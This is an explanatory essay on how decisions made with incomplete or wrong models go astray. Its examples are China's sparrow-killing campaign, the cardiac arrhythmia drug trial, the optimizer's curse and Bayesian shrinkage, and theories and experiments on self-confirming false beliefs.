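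Scaled up to all of China, the estimates imply that killing sparrows reduced rice and wheat harvests by about 27 million tons, or 20% of the total shortfall in those crops from 1959 to 1961. The share ranges from 13% to 26% under other assumptions, so most of the decline in harvests had other causes. The calculation assumes that losses rose in proportion to the score and that a county with a score of zero lost nothing, although locusts cross county borders.

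To check whether losses of this size were plausible, Frank and colleagues used a standard model of predators and prey. If there are *x* pests and *y* predators, the number of pests changes at the rate *rx* − *αxy*, where *r* is how fast pests multiply and *α* is how effectively predators eat them. The pest population is steady when *y* = *r*/*α*. Removing a fifth of the predators from this steady state makes pests start to multiply at a rate of 0.2*r*, and the increase compounds while predators stay scarce. In 2,000 simulations that removed between 1% and 20% of the predators, crop damage rose by up to 40%. The researchers took the parameter values from other applications, so the simulations show only that moderate losses of predators could have done so much damage.

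### How far can the suitability score be trusted?

The score measures where sparrows could live, not how many there were. Frank and colleagues tested it against counts that trained observers made along fixed routes in the United States. Counties with higher scores had more birds on average, but a regression on the score explained only about 8% of the variation in counts across 518 species, and about 20% for the group of species that includes the house sparrow. If the score's errors as a measure of sparrow numbers are random, they would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

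A more worrying possibility is that the score reflects something else about a county. The conditions that suit sparrows also tend to suit rats, flies and mosquitoes, so the study can't separate the effects of killing each. But killing rats should have raised harvests, if anything. The results also hold when the researchers control for how well each county suits each crop, and for several other policies of the Great Leap Forward, the wider program of forced industrialization and collective farming. Nobody has a county-by-county record of insect outbreaks, so the crucial link between missing sparrows and ruined crops is inferred.

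### From lost grain to deaths

Frank and colleagues attribute nearly two million deaths to the campaign, or about 6.5% of all deaths during the famine. This estimate is less certain than the one for crops. Their alternative calculations range from 1.8% (roughly half a million deaths) to 6.7%, so the main estimate is near the top. The effect is also concentrated in 1960, when a county one standard deviation higher in suitability had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, compared with an average death rate of 33.9. Averaged over 1958 to 1961, the effect of the continuous suitability score on deaths is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although counties above the median score had clearly higher death rates than those below it.

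Lost grain alone probably wouldn't have killed so many. The state took a share of each county's crop to redistribute, and between 1958 and 1960 that share rose more in the counties that suited sparrows, just as their harvests were falling. The researchers think this was probably because the government expected those counties to have more grain now that their sparrows were gone. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin still declared that "crop yield has been growing steadily." If this explanation is right, the mistaken belief that killing sparrows would increase the harvest led the government first to reduce it and then to take more of what was left.

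The government was right that sparrows eat grain, which makes up most of their diet in winter. But its model left out the insects that sparrows eat in spring and summer and feed to their young. Insects can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. This missing causal link made the model incomplete in the sense used earlier.

Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned Mao that killing sparrows could lead to outbreaks of pests. He said this had happened to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 and later had to import them. Zhu also pointed to cities in the United States and Australia that had brought in sparrows to control pests, and asked for more research on the harm and good that sparrows do before any decision. The campaign may have been reasonable given what the farmers had seen, but it was much harder to justify given the evidence available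 to the government.

Signs of harm appeared within about a year. Insect outbreaks increased in the countryside in 1959, and insects stripped the leaves from trees in major cities. That November, the Academy's party secretary sent Mao a report with data on what sparrows eat. Mao called off the killing in March 1960 and replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. By then few sparrows were left, and China reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to confirm. Rice and wheat harvests didn't approach their earlier levels until about 1964.

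### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People in the sparrow campaign could at least see the insects, but doctors in the 1980s could not see the harm done by two heart drugs they prescribed.

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Most don't notice them. But according to CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, a registry entry for an early study of the drugs, research had linked complex extra beats to a higher risk of sudden death, and more severe heart damage did not seem to be the only reason for the link. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* quotes an account of a plausible mechanism, in which extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. So it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

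There were already some reasons for doubt. According to the main trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, beta-blockers were the only drugs of this general kind that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they might have done so through their other effects. Trials of the other drugs had shown no significant benefit, but most were small and hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats.

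In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that divided 502 patients among four drugs and a placebo. A drug counted as successful if it cut extra heartbeats by at least 70% and nearly eliminated runs of them. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that flecainide did this in 83% of patients and the placebo in 37%. Flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, also seemed to have fewer adverse effects than the placebo.

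The pilot, with about 100 patients in each group, was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. At the death rates later found in the main trial, about three patients would have died within ten months on the placebo and about eight on one of these drugs. A difference that large would arise about one time in five even if the drug made no difference to survival.

The main trial began in 1987 and aimed to enroll 4,400 patients. Investigators first gave each patient a drug and admitted only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the trial tested the theory under the conditions most favorable to it. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on the drug or switch to a placebo. The placebo group was a much better stand-in for the default than the low-suitability counties in China, because chance alone decided who was in it.

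*Preliminary report*, published during the trial, and the final analysis, summarized in the medical digest Journal Watch (1991), give these numbers of deaths after an average of ten months.

| Report | Deaths on encainide or flecainide | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| *Preliminary report* (1989) | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Journal Watch, on the 1991 analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

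The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but *Preliminary report* found 33 such deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests in the drug group and only 9 in the placebo group. By the 1989 figures, patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), which is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

The doctors were right that extra beats predict sudden death and that the drugs suppress them, but they wrongly inferred that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. A sign of danger can identify patients at risk even if removing it doesn't help them, and in this case the drugs used to remove it were themselves dangerous. Exactly how they caused the extra deaths was still unclear in 1991. A more recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes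 the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts.

This model was incomplete in a slightly different way from the Chinese government's. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, points out that the drugs' official labeling already stated that they could make abnormal rhythms worse in some patients, but that advertisements in medical journals had played this down. Doctors' model therefore included the harm, but they seem to have given it far too low a probability.

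The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, whose early results had shown no clear excess of deaths. They changed the trial to include patients at greater risk, who presumably had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they also stopped this part early, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

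The trial covered people who had recently had a heart attack and had few or no symptoms from their extra beats, so it does not show that the drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by extending the warning to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

On April 11, 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the interim figures and was surprised to find excess deaths among patients on the drugs. Drug makers estimated at the time that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide. An ordinary doctor had almost no way to notice the problem. With 20 patients like those in the trial, a doctor could expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months on the drugs and 0.6 without them. In the pilot study, 19% of the patients on the placebo had a serious event within a year that a doctor could have blamed on a drug if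 they had been taking one. Meanwhile, the drugs appeared to work by the measure doctors were watching, because patients' heart recordings showed fewer extra beats.

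## Why do the options that look best tend to fall short?

An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if its estimate for each option is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and attributed it to the act of choosing, not to any bias in the estimates. An option can rank first because it is good or because the agent has overrated it, so overrated options are more common at the top of the ranking than elsewhere.

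### Three options worth nothing

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true expected value of zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve around zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The recommended option's true expected value is still zero, so its actual value falls short of the estimate by 0.85 on average. If the standard deviation were $10 million, the average shortfall would be $8.5 million.

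More options give more chances to overestimate one by a large amount. The table's figures come from the part of Smith and Winkler's paper that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, except for the last row, which comes from a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

| Number of equally good options | Average shortfall, in standard deviations of the error |
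|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the options being equally good. As before, M is the model's estimate, T is the true expected value, *a* is the chosen option and *b* is the best one. M(*a*) is at least M(*b*) and T(*a*) is at most T(*b*), so

M(a) − T(a) ≥ M(b) − T(b).

The right-hand side averages zero, because *b* is the same option whatever the estimates are, and its estimate is right on average. The left-hand side is never smaller, so it averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that it averages exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option.

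The size of the shortfall depends partly on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average shortfall is zero. Smith and Winkler expect some shared error in practice, since rival plans for an oil field may all use the same estimate of how much oil it holds.

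### Disappointment and bad choices

An option can fall short of its forecast even when no better option was available. The analyst with three worthless options can't choose badly, because they are all the same, yet the average shortfall is larger than it would be if their values differed. The next table gives results for three options worth −*g*, 0 and *g*. The shortfalls come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because a simulation error made the originally published figures too low.

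| Gap *g* between true values | Average shortfall from the forecast | Average loss from not choosing the best option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The shortfall shrinks steadily as the gap between the options' actual values grows. The average loss from choosing the wrong option is largest when the gap is moderate, because the agent loses nothing by choosing between equally good options and rarely chooses wrongly when the gap is wide.

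An identity in Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connects the two columns:

M(a) − T(a) = [M(a) − T(b)] + [T(b) − T(a)].

The shortfall is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option, plus any value lost by not choosing that option. With a gap of 1, the shortfall averages 0.54, with 0.22 from the first part and 0.32 from the second. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 for this case, and their other mistaken figures also match the first part. Their faulty simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the chosen one.

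In a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) writes that the trouble is an over-optimistic estimate of what decisions will achieve, not bad decisions. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied the effect independently in a 2007 paper on decision trees. Their agent will face one of many situations, each with two options. To value the whole plan, it takes the higher estimate in each situation and averages the results. Averaging doesn't remove the error, because every situation contributes an overestimate. If the two options are equally good in every situation and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the plan looks 0.56 better than it is, whether it covers ten situations or a thousand.

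Over-optimism can still lead to a worse choice when the agent compares its top-rated option with a default. Suppose the agent knows that doing nothing is worth exactly 0.5 but has to estimate the values of three alternatives, all of which are actually worth zero. The highest of the three estimates will exceed 0.5 about two times in three, and each time the agent will give up the default for something worse. This happens because the agent can overrate the alternatives but not the default, whose value it knows.

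### Noisy estimates and shrinkage

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the same problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. The largest of nine such errors averages about 12 coins, so the 60 is probably too high. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

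Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here means a distribution of true values for options of this kind before the agent has studied any of them. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations *s* and *e*, the calculation is

adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior average, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the prior average, and moves noisier estimates further. Forecasts of distant effects would usually shrink a great deal.

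When all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, *w* is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, models charity programs whose numbers of lives saved have a standard deviation of 100 around an average of zero. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50, so *w* is 0.8. An estimate of 250 lives drops to 200 and an estimate of 200 drops to 160, so the evaluator still funds the same program but expects less from it.

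In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) gives a formula for the size of the original overestimate. In this notation, it is *e* × √(1 − *w*) times the figure in the first table above. For 30 programs, the formula gives about 46 lives, close to the median of roughly 50 in titotal's ten thousand simulations.

With unequal noise, the ranking can change. Suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

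| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 5 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weight *w* | 4 / 4.25 = 0.94 | 4 / 13 = 0.31 |
| Adjusted estimate | 4.7 | 2.5 |

B looks better than A by 3 before the adjustment but worse by about 2.2 after it. A true value of 8 would be four standard deviations above the average, while an error of several points is common for an estimate as noisy as B's. B would need an estimate of about 15.3 to match A after the adjustment. The adjusted figures are still averages, so there is about a one in ten chance that B is the better option.

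*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that the method works if the prior and the error sizes are right. The adjusted estimate is then the option's average true value across all cases where the agent would see the same estimates. Picking the highest adjusted estimate introduces no bias, because the pick depends only on information the adjustment already used. The shortfall therefore averages zero, and no other way of choosing from the same estimates does better on average.

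How much shrinkage improves the choice depends on how unequal the noise is. In another of titotal's simulations, 15 programs have errors with a standard deviation of 50, and 15 "speculative" programs have errors four times as large. Neither group is better on average. An evaluator who goes by the raw estimates picks a speculative program 93% of the time, and that program is worse than the top-rated program in the other group about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programs would save nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage multiplies the estimates by 0.2 for speculative programs and 0.8 for the others. The evaluator then chooses correctly between the top-rated programs of the two groups 75% of the time, and saves more lives than by using the raw estimates or ignoring the speculative programs.

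Gelman's remark that the decisions aren't bad is therefore right for equally noisy estimates, but not in general.

### Where does the prior come from?

Ben-Haim objects that the agent has to get these probability distributions from somewhere. The prior is part of the agent's world model, so it can be wrong, and the choice between A and B depends on it. B would come out ahead if true values had a standard deviation above about 3.8 instead of 2, or an average above about 3.5 instead of 0. The proof that shortfalls average zero fails if the prior doesn't match the real distribution. A prior that is too wide shrinks the estimates too little, so part of the overestimate remains.

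The error sizes are just as hard to estimate, because an evaluator sees only the estimates, and their spread reflects both real differences and mistakes. titotal adds that correlated errors call for less shrinkage, that the shapes of the distributions matter because the top options are extreme cases, and that closer scrutiny of the leading options may already have removed some of the excess. Correcting for noise also introduces new assumptions, which could make the choice worse if they are poor enough.

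One reply is that leaving the estimates alone is no more neutral than adjusting them with a prior. It leads to the same choices as an infinitely wide prior, under which a true value of 8 million is as likely as a true value of 8. Few people believe that about charities or investments, so a rough prior will often be better than none.

Past estimates can also supply the prior. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2.5 and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the true values must have a variance of 2.5² − 1.5² = 4, which gives the standard deviation of 2 used above. Researchers at Meta do something similar for the company's online experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so when the agent has selected the results it is analyzing.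 They therefore adjust the amount of shrinkage to each experiment. In a later paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that this removed more bias than existing methods, in simulations and in real experiments at Meta, even when some of the method's assumptions were badly wrong. A company that runs many similar experiments is in an unusually good position to estimate a prior this way, because it has a record of results that a government considering its first nationwide campaign lacks.

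An agent can also avoid relying on a prior by collecting a second, independent set of estimates. It chooses with the first set and uses the second to forecast what the chosen option will deliver. Errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so the forecast is right on average. However, data set aside for the forecast can't help with the choice, and this method doesn't stop the agent from picking option B.

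The best way to correct for over-optimism depends on what the agent wants to know. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare treatments and found that uncorrected estimates worked best for picking the best treatment. For forecasting the winner's result, splitting the data worked better when the treatments were similar, and making no correction worked better when they differed greatly. Corrections also tend to make an estimate less precise, so a manager who uses one may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats the default.

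None of these methods deals with an error that the agent has no reason to suspect. The standard deviation of 0.5 for option A might describe only the scatter in the data. If the model omits a side effect that lowers A's value by 10, shrinkage will still put the estimate of A's value at 4.7.

### Do chosen projects fall short in practice?

Large transport projects often fall short of their forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, cite a review of 21 studies in which average cost overruns ranged from 0% to 50%. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has long studied such projects, argued that honest errors would scatter around zero, so promoters must be misrepresenting the figures. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that errors can scatter around zero across all proposals and still be skewed in one direction among the ones selected for building.

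To see how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, created forecasts by adding random errors but no deliberate distortion, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of about 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by about 15%. With errors of about 50%, both figures rose to around 30%.

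Tightening the standard made the forecasts for accepted projects less accurate. When the simulated planners accepted only one project in ten, with errors of about 40%, costs overran by almost 40% and forecasts overstated benefits by almost 30%. A government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs will therefore see larger forecast errors. But the selected projects still had much better true ratios than randomly chosen ones, so the forecasts were worth using.

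The simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the observed size, but not that it did. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. It is hard to tell selection from deception using only data on finished projects, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have cost.

Peer review offers a more direct test, because a second committee can judge the same papers. Arbuzov discusses two years in which NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other did not accept 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. Evidently, much of what earned a paper a high rating was specific to the committee that judged it. However, some of the disagreement may reflect lasting differences in taste rather than chance, and neither committee's verdict is a paper's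 true value.

A few forecasts in charity have been compared with later results. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell describes four grants it had selected partly for their high estimated cost-effectiveness.

| Program | Result compared with the forecast |
|---|---|
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in Nigeria | about twice as cost-effective |
| Chlorine dispensers at water points | about a third as many users |
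| Malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | about as cost-effective, or slightly more |
| Help for Tanzania's government in supplying a pneumonia drug | about as cost-effective |

The four grants show no general tendency to fall short of their forecasts. The forecast for the $17 million vaccination grant was about 4,000 deaths averted, and the later estimate was about 8,000, mainly because each enrolled child cost half as much as expected. But four grants are far too few to measure an average, particularly when GiveWell chose them as examples for a webinar. The later figures are also partly estimates. For instance, GiveWell counted the enrolled children but had no new trial to measure how many deaths the vaccinations prevented.

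The errors are large enough for selection to matter. Alex Cohen, a program director at GiveWell, called its forecasts "pretty noisy" and recalled that the vaccination grant had been close to the minimum standard for funding. titotal reports that GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, and that GiveWell thinks its close scrutiny already reduces the problem. GiveWell does discount some weak evidence. For deworming programs, where evidence for the main benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, it multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. If the prior average is zero, that is the right adjustment for an estimate whose errors have a standard deviation about 2.6 times that of the true effects. titotal still worries that, because GiveWell adjusts each program separately, a program that remains much less certain than another after equal scrutiny will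 keep its advantage in the ranking.

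## Does experience correct a wrong model?

GiveWell checked four of its forecasts against later results. An agent that does this regularly will often discover its mistakes. But it can also settle on a false belief and keep it however much evidence arrives, because it sees only the results of the actions it chose and interprets them using its own model.

### Results the agent never sees

Suppose the government that kills birds to save grain still uses a straight-line model but re-estimates the slope after each harvest, and that the birds recover fully between years. In the first year it kills every bird, expecting a yield of 120, but gets 80. Killing none would have given 100. It concludes that each percentage point of birds killed lowers the yield by 0.2, so the next year it kills none, expects 100 and gets 100.

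Experience has ended the damage but left the government with a new false belief. Killing a quarter of the birds would raise the yield to 102.5, but the government now thinks that doing so would lower the yield to 95. It won't discover this mistake, because a year without killing yields 100 whatever the effect of killing is.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) calls a belief stable if an agent who acts on it gets, on average, exactly the results it expects, so nothing the agent sees gives it a reason to change its mind.

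Pessimism about an action lasts especially well, since a pessimist avoids the action that would prove the pessimism wrong. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, applies this to investors. Extreme pessimists about the stock market stay out of it and remain pessimists, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like. (Whether a pessimist should pay to explore is a separate question, taken up later.)

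### Results read through the wrong model

Plentiful evidence about an action doesn't help much if the agent misreads it. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, analyze an instructor who praises or criticizes students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the instructor's comments don't affect the second. Because of regression to the mean, students who did badly the first time usually do better the next, and those who did well usually do worse. The instructor's model omits this effect, so the instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it.

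If the instructor honestly praises above-average performances and criticizes the rest, criticized students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and praised students fall by the same amount. The instructor therefore starts criticizing some good performances, stopping only where the penalty for insincerity outweighs the imagined benefit. If that penalty is twice the size of the lie, the instructor ends up criticizing about 81% of performances. The instructor then praises only the very best students, who drop by 1.43 standard deviations on average in their next performance, while criticized students improve by 0.33. The apparent advantage of criticism grows from 1.60 to 1.76 standard deviations because the instructor's policy determines which performances are followed by praise and which by criticism.

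The instructor has reached what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent takes the actions that are best by its own beliefs, and it gives weight only to the settings of its model that come closest to the truth, given those actions. If several agents interact, this has to hold for each of them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

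The "closest" model here is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real probabilities. For a single action, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each result's real probability to the model's probability, averaged over the results using the real probabilities. It is zero if the model has every probability right and positive otherwise. For an agent that takes several actions, the divergence is averaged across them, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Actions it never takes have zero weight, so it can go on believing anything about them that its model allows.

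In the biased coin example from earlier, the bet costs $1 and pays $6 on heads, and the real chance of heads is 0.1. Suppose the agent is sure that the chance is either 0.3 or 0.5. The divergence is 0.12 for 0.3 and 0.37 for 0.5, so 0.3 is closer. After twenty tosses with two heads, the evidence favors 0.3 over 0.5 by about 154 to 1, and further tosses make the agent surer of 0.3. At 0.3 the bet looks worth $0.80, so the agent keeps betting and loses $0.40 a toss on average.

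This is an equilibrium, but the belief is not stable, because the agent expects to gain 80 cents a toss and instead loses 40. An agent that tracked its winnings and losses could notice the discrepancy, although no setting of its model would explain it.

An agent with a misspecified model may never settle on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller with no costs who can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, the seller sells 34 units at a price of 2, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but less steeply than they really do. A seller who charges 2 comes to believe that a price of 10 would bring in 100, and raises the price. After a long spell at 10, every version of the model that fits the low sales implies that 2 is better. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges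 10, the worse price, one time in 36.

### How an overconfident agent misleads itself

Heidhues and colleagues study a case where the agent's attempts to correct its actions make its beliefs worse. Output is the agent's ability plus a term for circumstances, minus a loss that grows with the mismatch between the agent's action and the circumstances. The agent overrates its ability by *D* and never revises that view. It tries to learn the circumstances from its output.

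Imagine a manager deciding how much work to delegate, where the circumstances are the team's talent and a more talented team should get more of the work. Measure ability and talent so that both are really zero, which makes zero the right amount to delegate. The manager overrates their own ability by *D* = 1. The loss is *k* = 0.8 times the mismatch. (The theorem that beliefs converge needs a smooth version of this loss, without the sharp corner at zero, but the straight-line version makes the arithmetic easy.)

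Suppose first that the manager has to keep delegation fixed at zero. Average output is zero, although the manager expected 1. A manager who is certain of their own ability has to blame the team, and looks for a level of talent *c* that explains the result:

1 + *c* − 0.8 × |*c*| = 0, which gives *c* = −1/1.8 = −0.56.

The manager now thinks the team is 0.56 worse than it is. The mistake does no harm, since delegation stays at the right level. It can even help, because the manager now predicts output correctly and would choose correctly between this job and another.

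A manager who is free to act on the belief cuts delegation to −0.56. This creates a real mismatch, so output falls to −0.44 instead of the +0.44 the manager expected. The manager concludes that the team is even worse than it seemed. The table shows how the process continues, assuming the manager keeps each level of delegation long enough to learn its average output.

| Adjustments so far | Believed talent, and delegation | Output expected | Average output obtained |
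|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 3 | −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 |
| 10 | −3.46 | −2.46 | −2.77 |
| Limit | −5.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |

The disappointments shrink and finally vanish only because the manager's expectations fall faster than output. Once the manager's beliefs settle, an error of 1 about their own ability has led to an error of 5 about the team and a permanent loss of 4. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because the manager would have ended up with more accurate beliefs and better results if they had been unable to respond to the evidence at all.

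They see a likely real case in what the management writers Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". After a subordinate disappoints, the manager tightens control and assigns duller tasks, and the subordinate's motivation and performance drop further. This is an illustration rather than a test, since the manager may have been right about the subordinate.

### Why higher stakes make the error worse

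In this example, the final error is *D*/(1 − *k*) and the final loss is *kD*/(1 − *k*). Both increase with *k*, so the manager's model ends up less accurate when misjudged delegation does more damage. If *D* = 1, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the error from 2 to 10 and the loss from 1 to 9. The manager doesn't recognize the damage as self-inflicted, so the greater it is, the worse the manager believes the team to be.

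Underrating oneself is much less dangerous. Suppose the manager underrates their own ability by 1. Output of zero now exceeds expectations, and the manager credits the team. If delegation stayed at zero, the manager's belief about the team would rise to 5. But a manager who acts on that belief expects an output of 4 and gets −4, which is impossible to reconcile with such a talented team. The belief falls back to 0.56, where the loss is 0.44. The bad results caused by the underconfident manager's false belief contradict that belief, instead of seeming to confirm it as they do for an overconfident manager. Heidhues and colleagues prove that with this kind of output the underconfident agent's loss always stays below *D*, however high the stakes.

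Overconfidence can also make an agent give up too soon. Suppose the manager could leave for a job worth −2. Leaving would be a mistake, because the present job is worth 0 if the manager delegates correctly. But after eight adjustments, the manager expects staying to be worth less than −2, so the manager leaves.

### Why the agent doesn't notice

At the stable belief, the manager's forecasts of average output are right. Heidhues and colleagues show that the differences between observed and forecast output also have the same distribution as the real random noise, so even infinitely many observations wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong.

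The test misses the error only because the manager has stopped varying the delegation level. At a level of −5, both the manager's model and the truth give an average output of −4. At a level of −4, the manager would expect −4.8 and get −3.2. At zero, the manager would expect −8 and get 0. No single belief about the team explains the output at both −5 and zero, so a manager who tried each level for long enough would have evidence against their opinion of themselves. But under the manager's own model, going back to zero would lower average output by 4 points with no benefit.

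The obvious objection to this theory is that people might revise their opinion of themselves. Heidhues and colleagues reply that psychologists find people very reluctant to lower it. They also analyze a version in which the agent is initially unsure of its ability and sees a measure that overstates its own contribution by 2*D*. The agent ends up overrating itself by exactly *D*, with the same false belief about its circumstances as before. This version answers the objection only if people have a lasting bias in how they perceive their own contributions.

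### When the mistake does no harm

Suppose instead that the manager chooses how hard to work, and that both output and the best level of effort depend only on the sum of the manager's ability and the team's talent. The manager still overrates themselves by 1 and comes to underrate the team by 1, so the errors cancel and the manager chooses the best level of effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that false beliefs about ability are harmless in the long run, for every size of error, essentially only when ability and circumstances affect output through a single combined quantity, such as this sum.

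Being unable to separate two unknown quantities in the data protects the agent here, because an error about one can completely cancel an error about the other, although statisticians usually consider it an obstacle to learning. In the delegation example the errors can't cancel, because how much the manager should delegate depends on the team's talent but not on the manager's ability.

A tax example from Esponda and Pouzo leads to a similar conclusion. A worker faces a progressive tax, whose rate rises with income, but believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If the worker models tax as a straight-line function of income that needn't start at zero, the worker learns the correct average rate on an extra dollar from experience and chooses the right effort. If the worker instead models tax as a fixed share of all income, the worker mistakes the average rate on all income for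 the rate on an extra dollar, which is higher, and works too much. Both models are wrong, but only the second leads to an error in the average rate on an extra dollar, which the choice of effort depends on.

### Do people really learn this way?

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on 171 men, most of them students at the University of Bonn. The participants took an intelligence test and estimated their rank on it a week later. Each then played six rounds, with four guesses per round at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. His score rose with his rank on the test and with the hidden number, and fell with the distance between his guess and the number. In the manager example's terms, *k* was 0.48. He had tables listing the combinations of rank and hidden number that would produce the score he saw, so he could conclude that he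 had ranked lower than he thought.

Participants alternated between two kinds of round. In half of the rounds, the feedback after each guess was the score for that guess. In the control rounds, the feedback after the second and third guesses was still based on the first guess, so participants couldn't mislead themselves by acting on a false belief. The table gives the average error of each guess (guess minus hidden number) relative to the first guess, which participants were told to set at zero.

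| Guess | Overconfident, feedback on each guess | Overconfident, control | Underconfident, feedback on each guess | Underconfident, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −3.7 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Third | −4.2 | −3.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | −4.5 | −3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The 79 overconfident men, who overrated their rank by about 30 percentage points on average, drifted further from the truth when the feedback responded to their guesses, but not in the control rounds. The 79 underconfident men overshot and then corrected themselves, much as the theory predicts. The same people played both kinds of round, so a difference in intelligence between the groups can't explain the contrast between rounds.

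The errors were smaller than the theory predicted from participants' initial self-ratings, by about 40% for the overconfident men and by more than half for the underconfident ones, mainly, it seems, because some participants did revise their opinion of themselves. The overconfident men's average overestimate of their rank fell from 29 percentage points to 17 over the session, and 18% ended with an accurate view. When Götte and Kozakiewicz allowed for changes in self-image from round to round, the theory explained 73.5% of the variation in third and fourth guesses instead of 52.3%.

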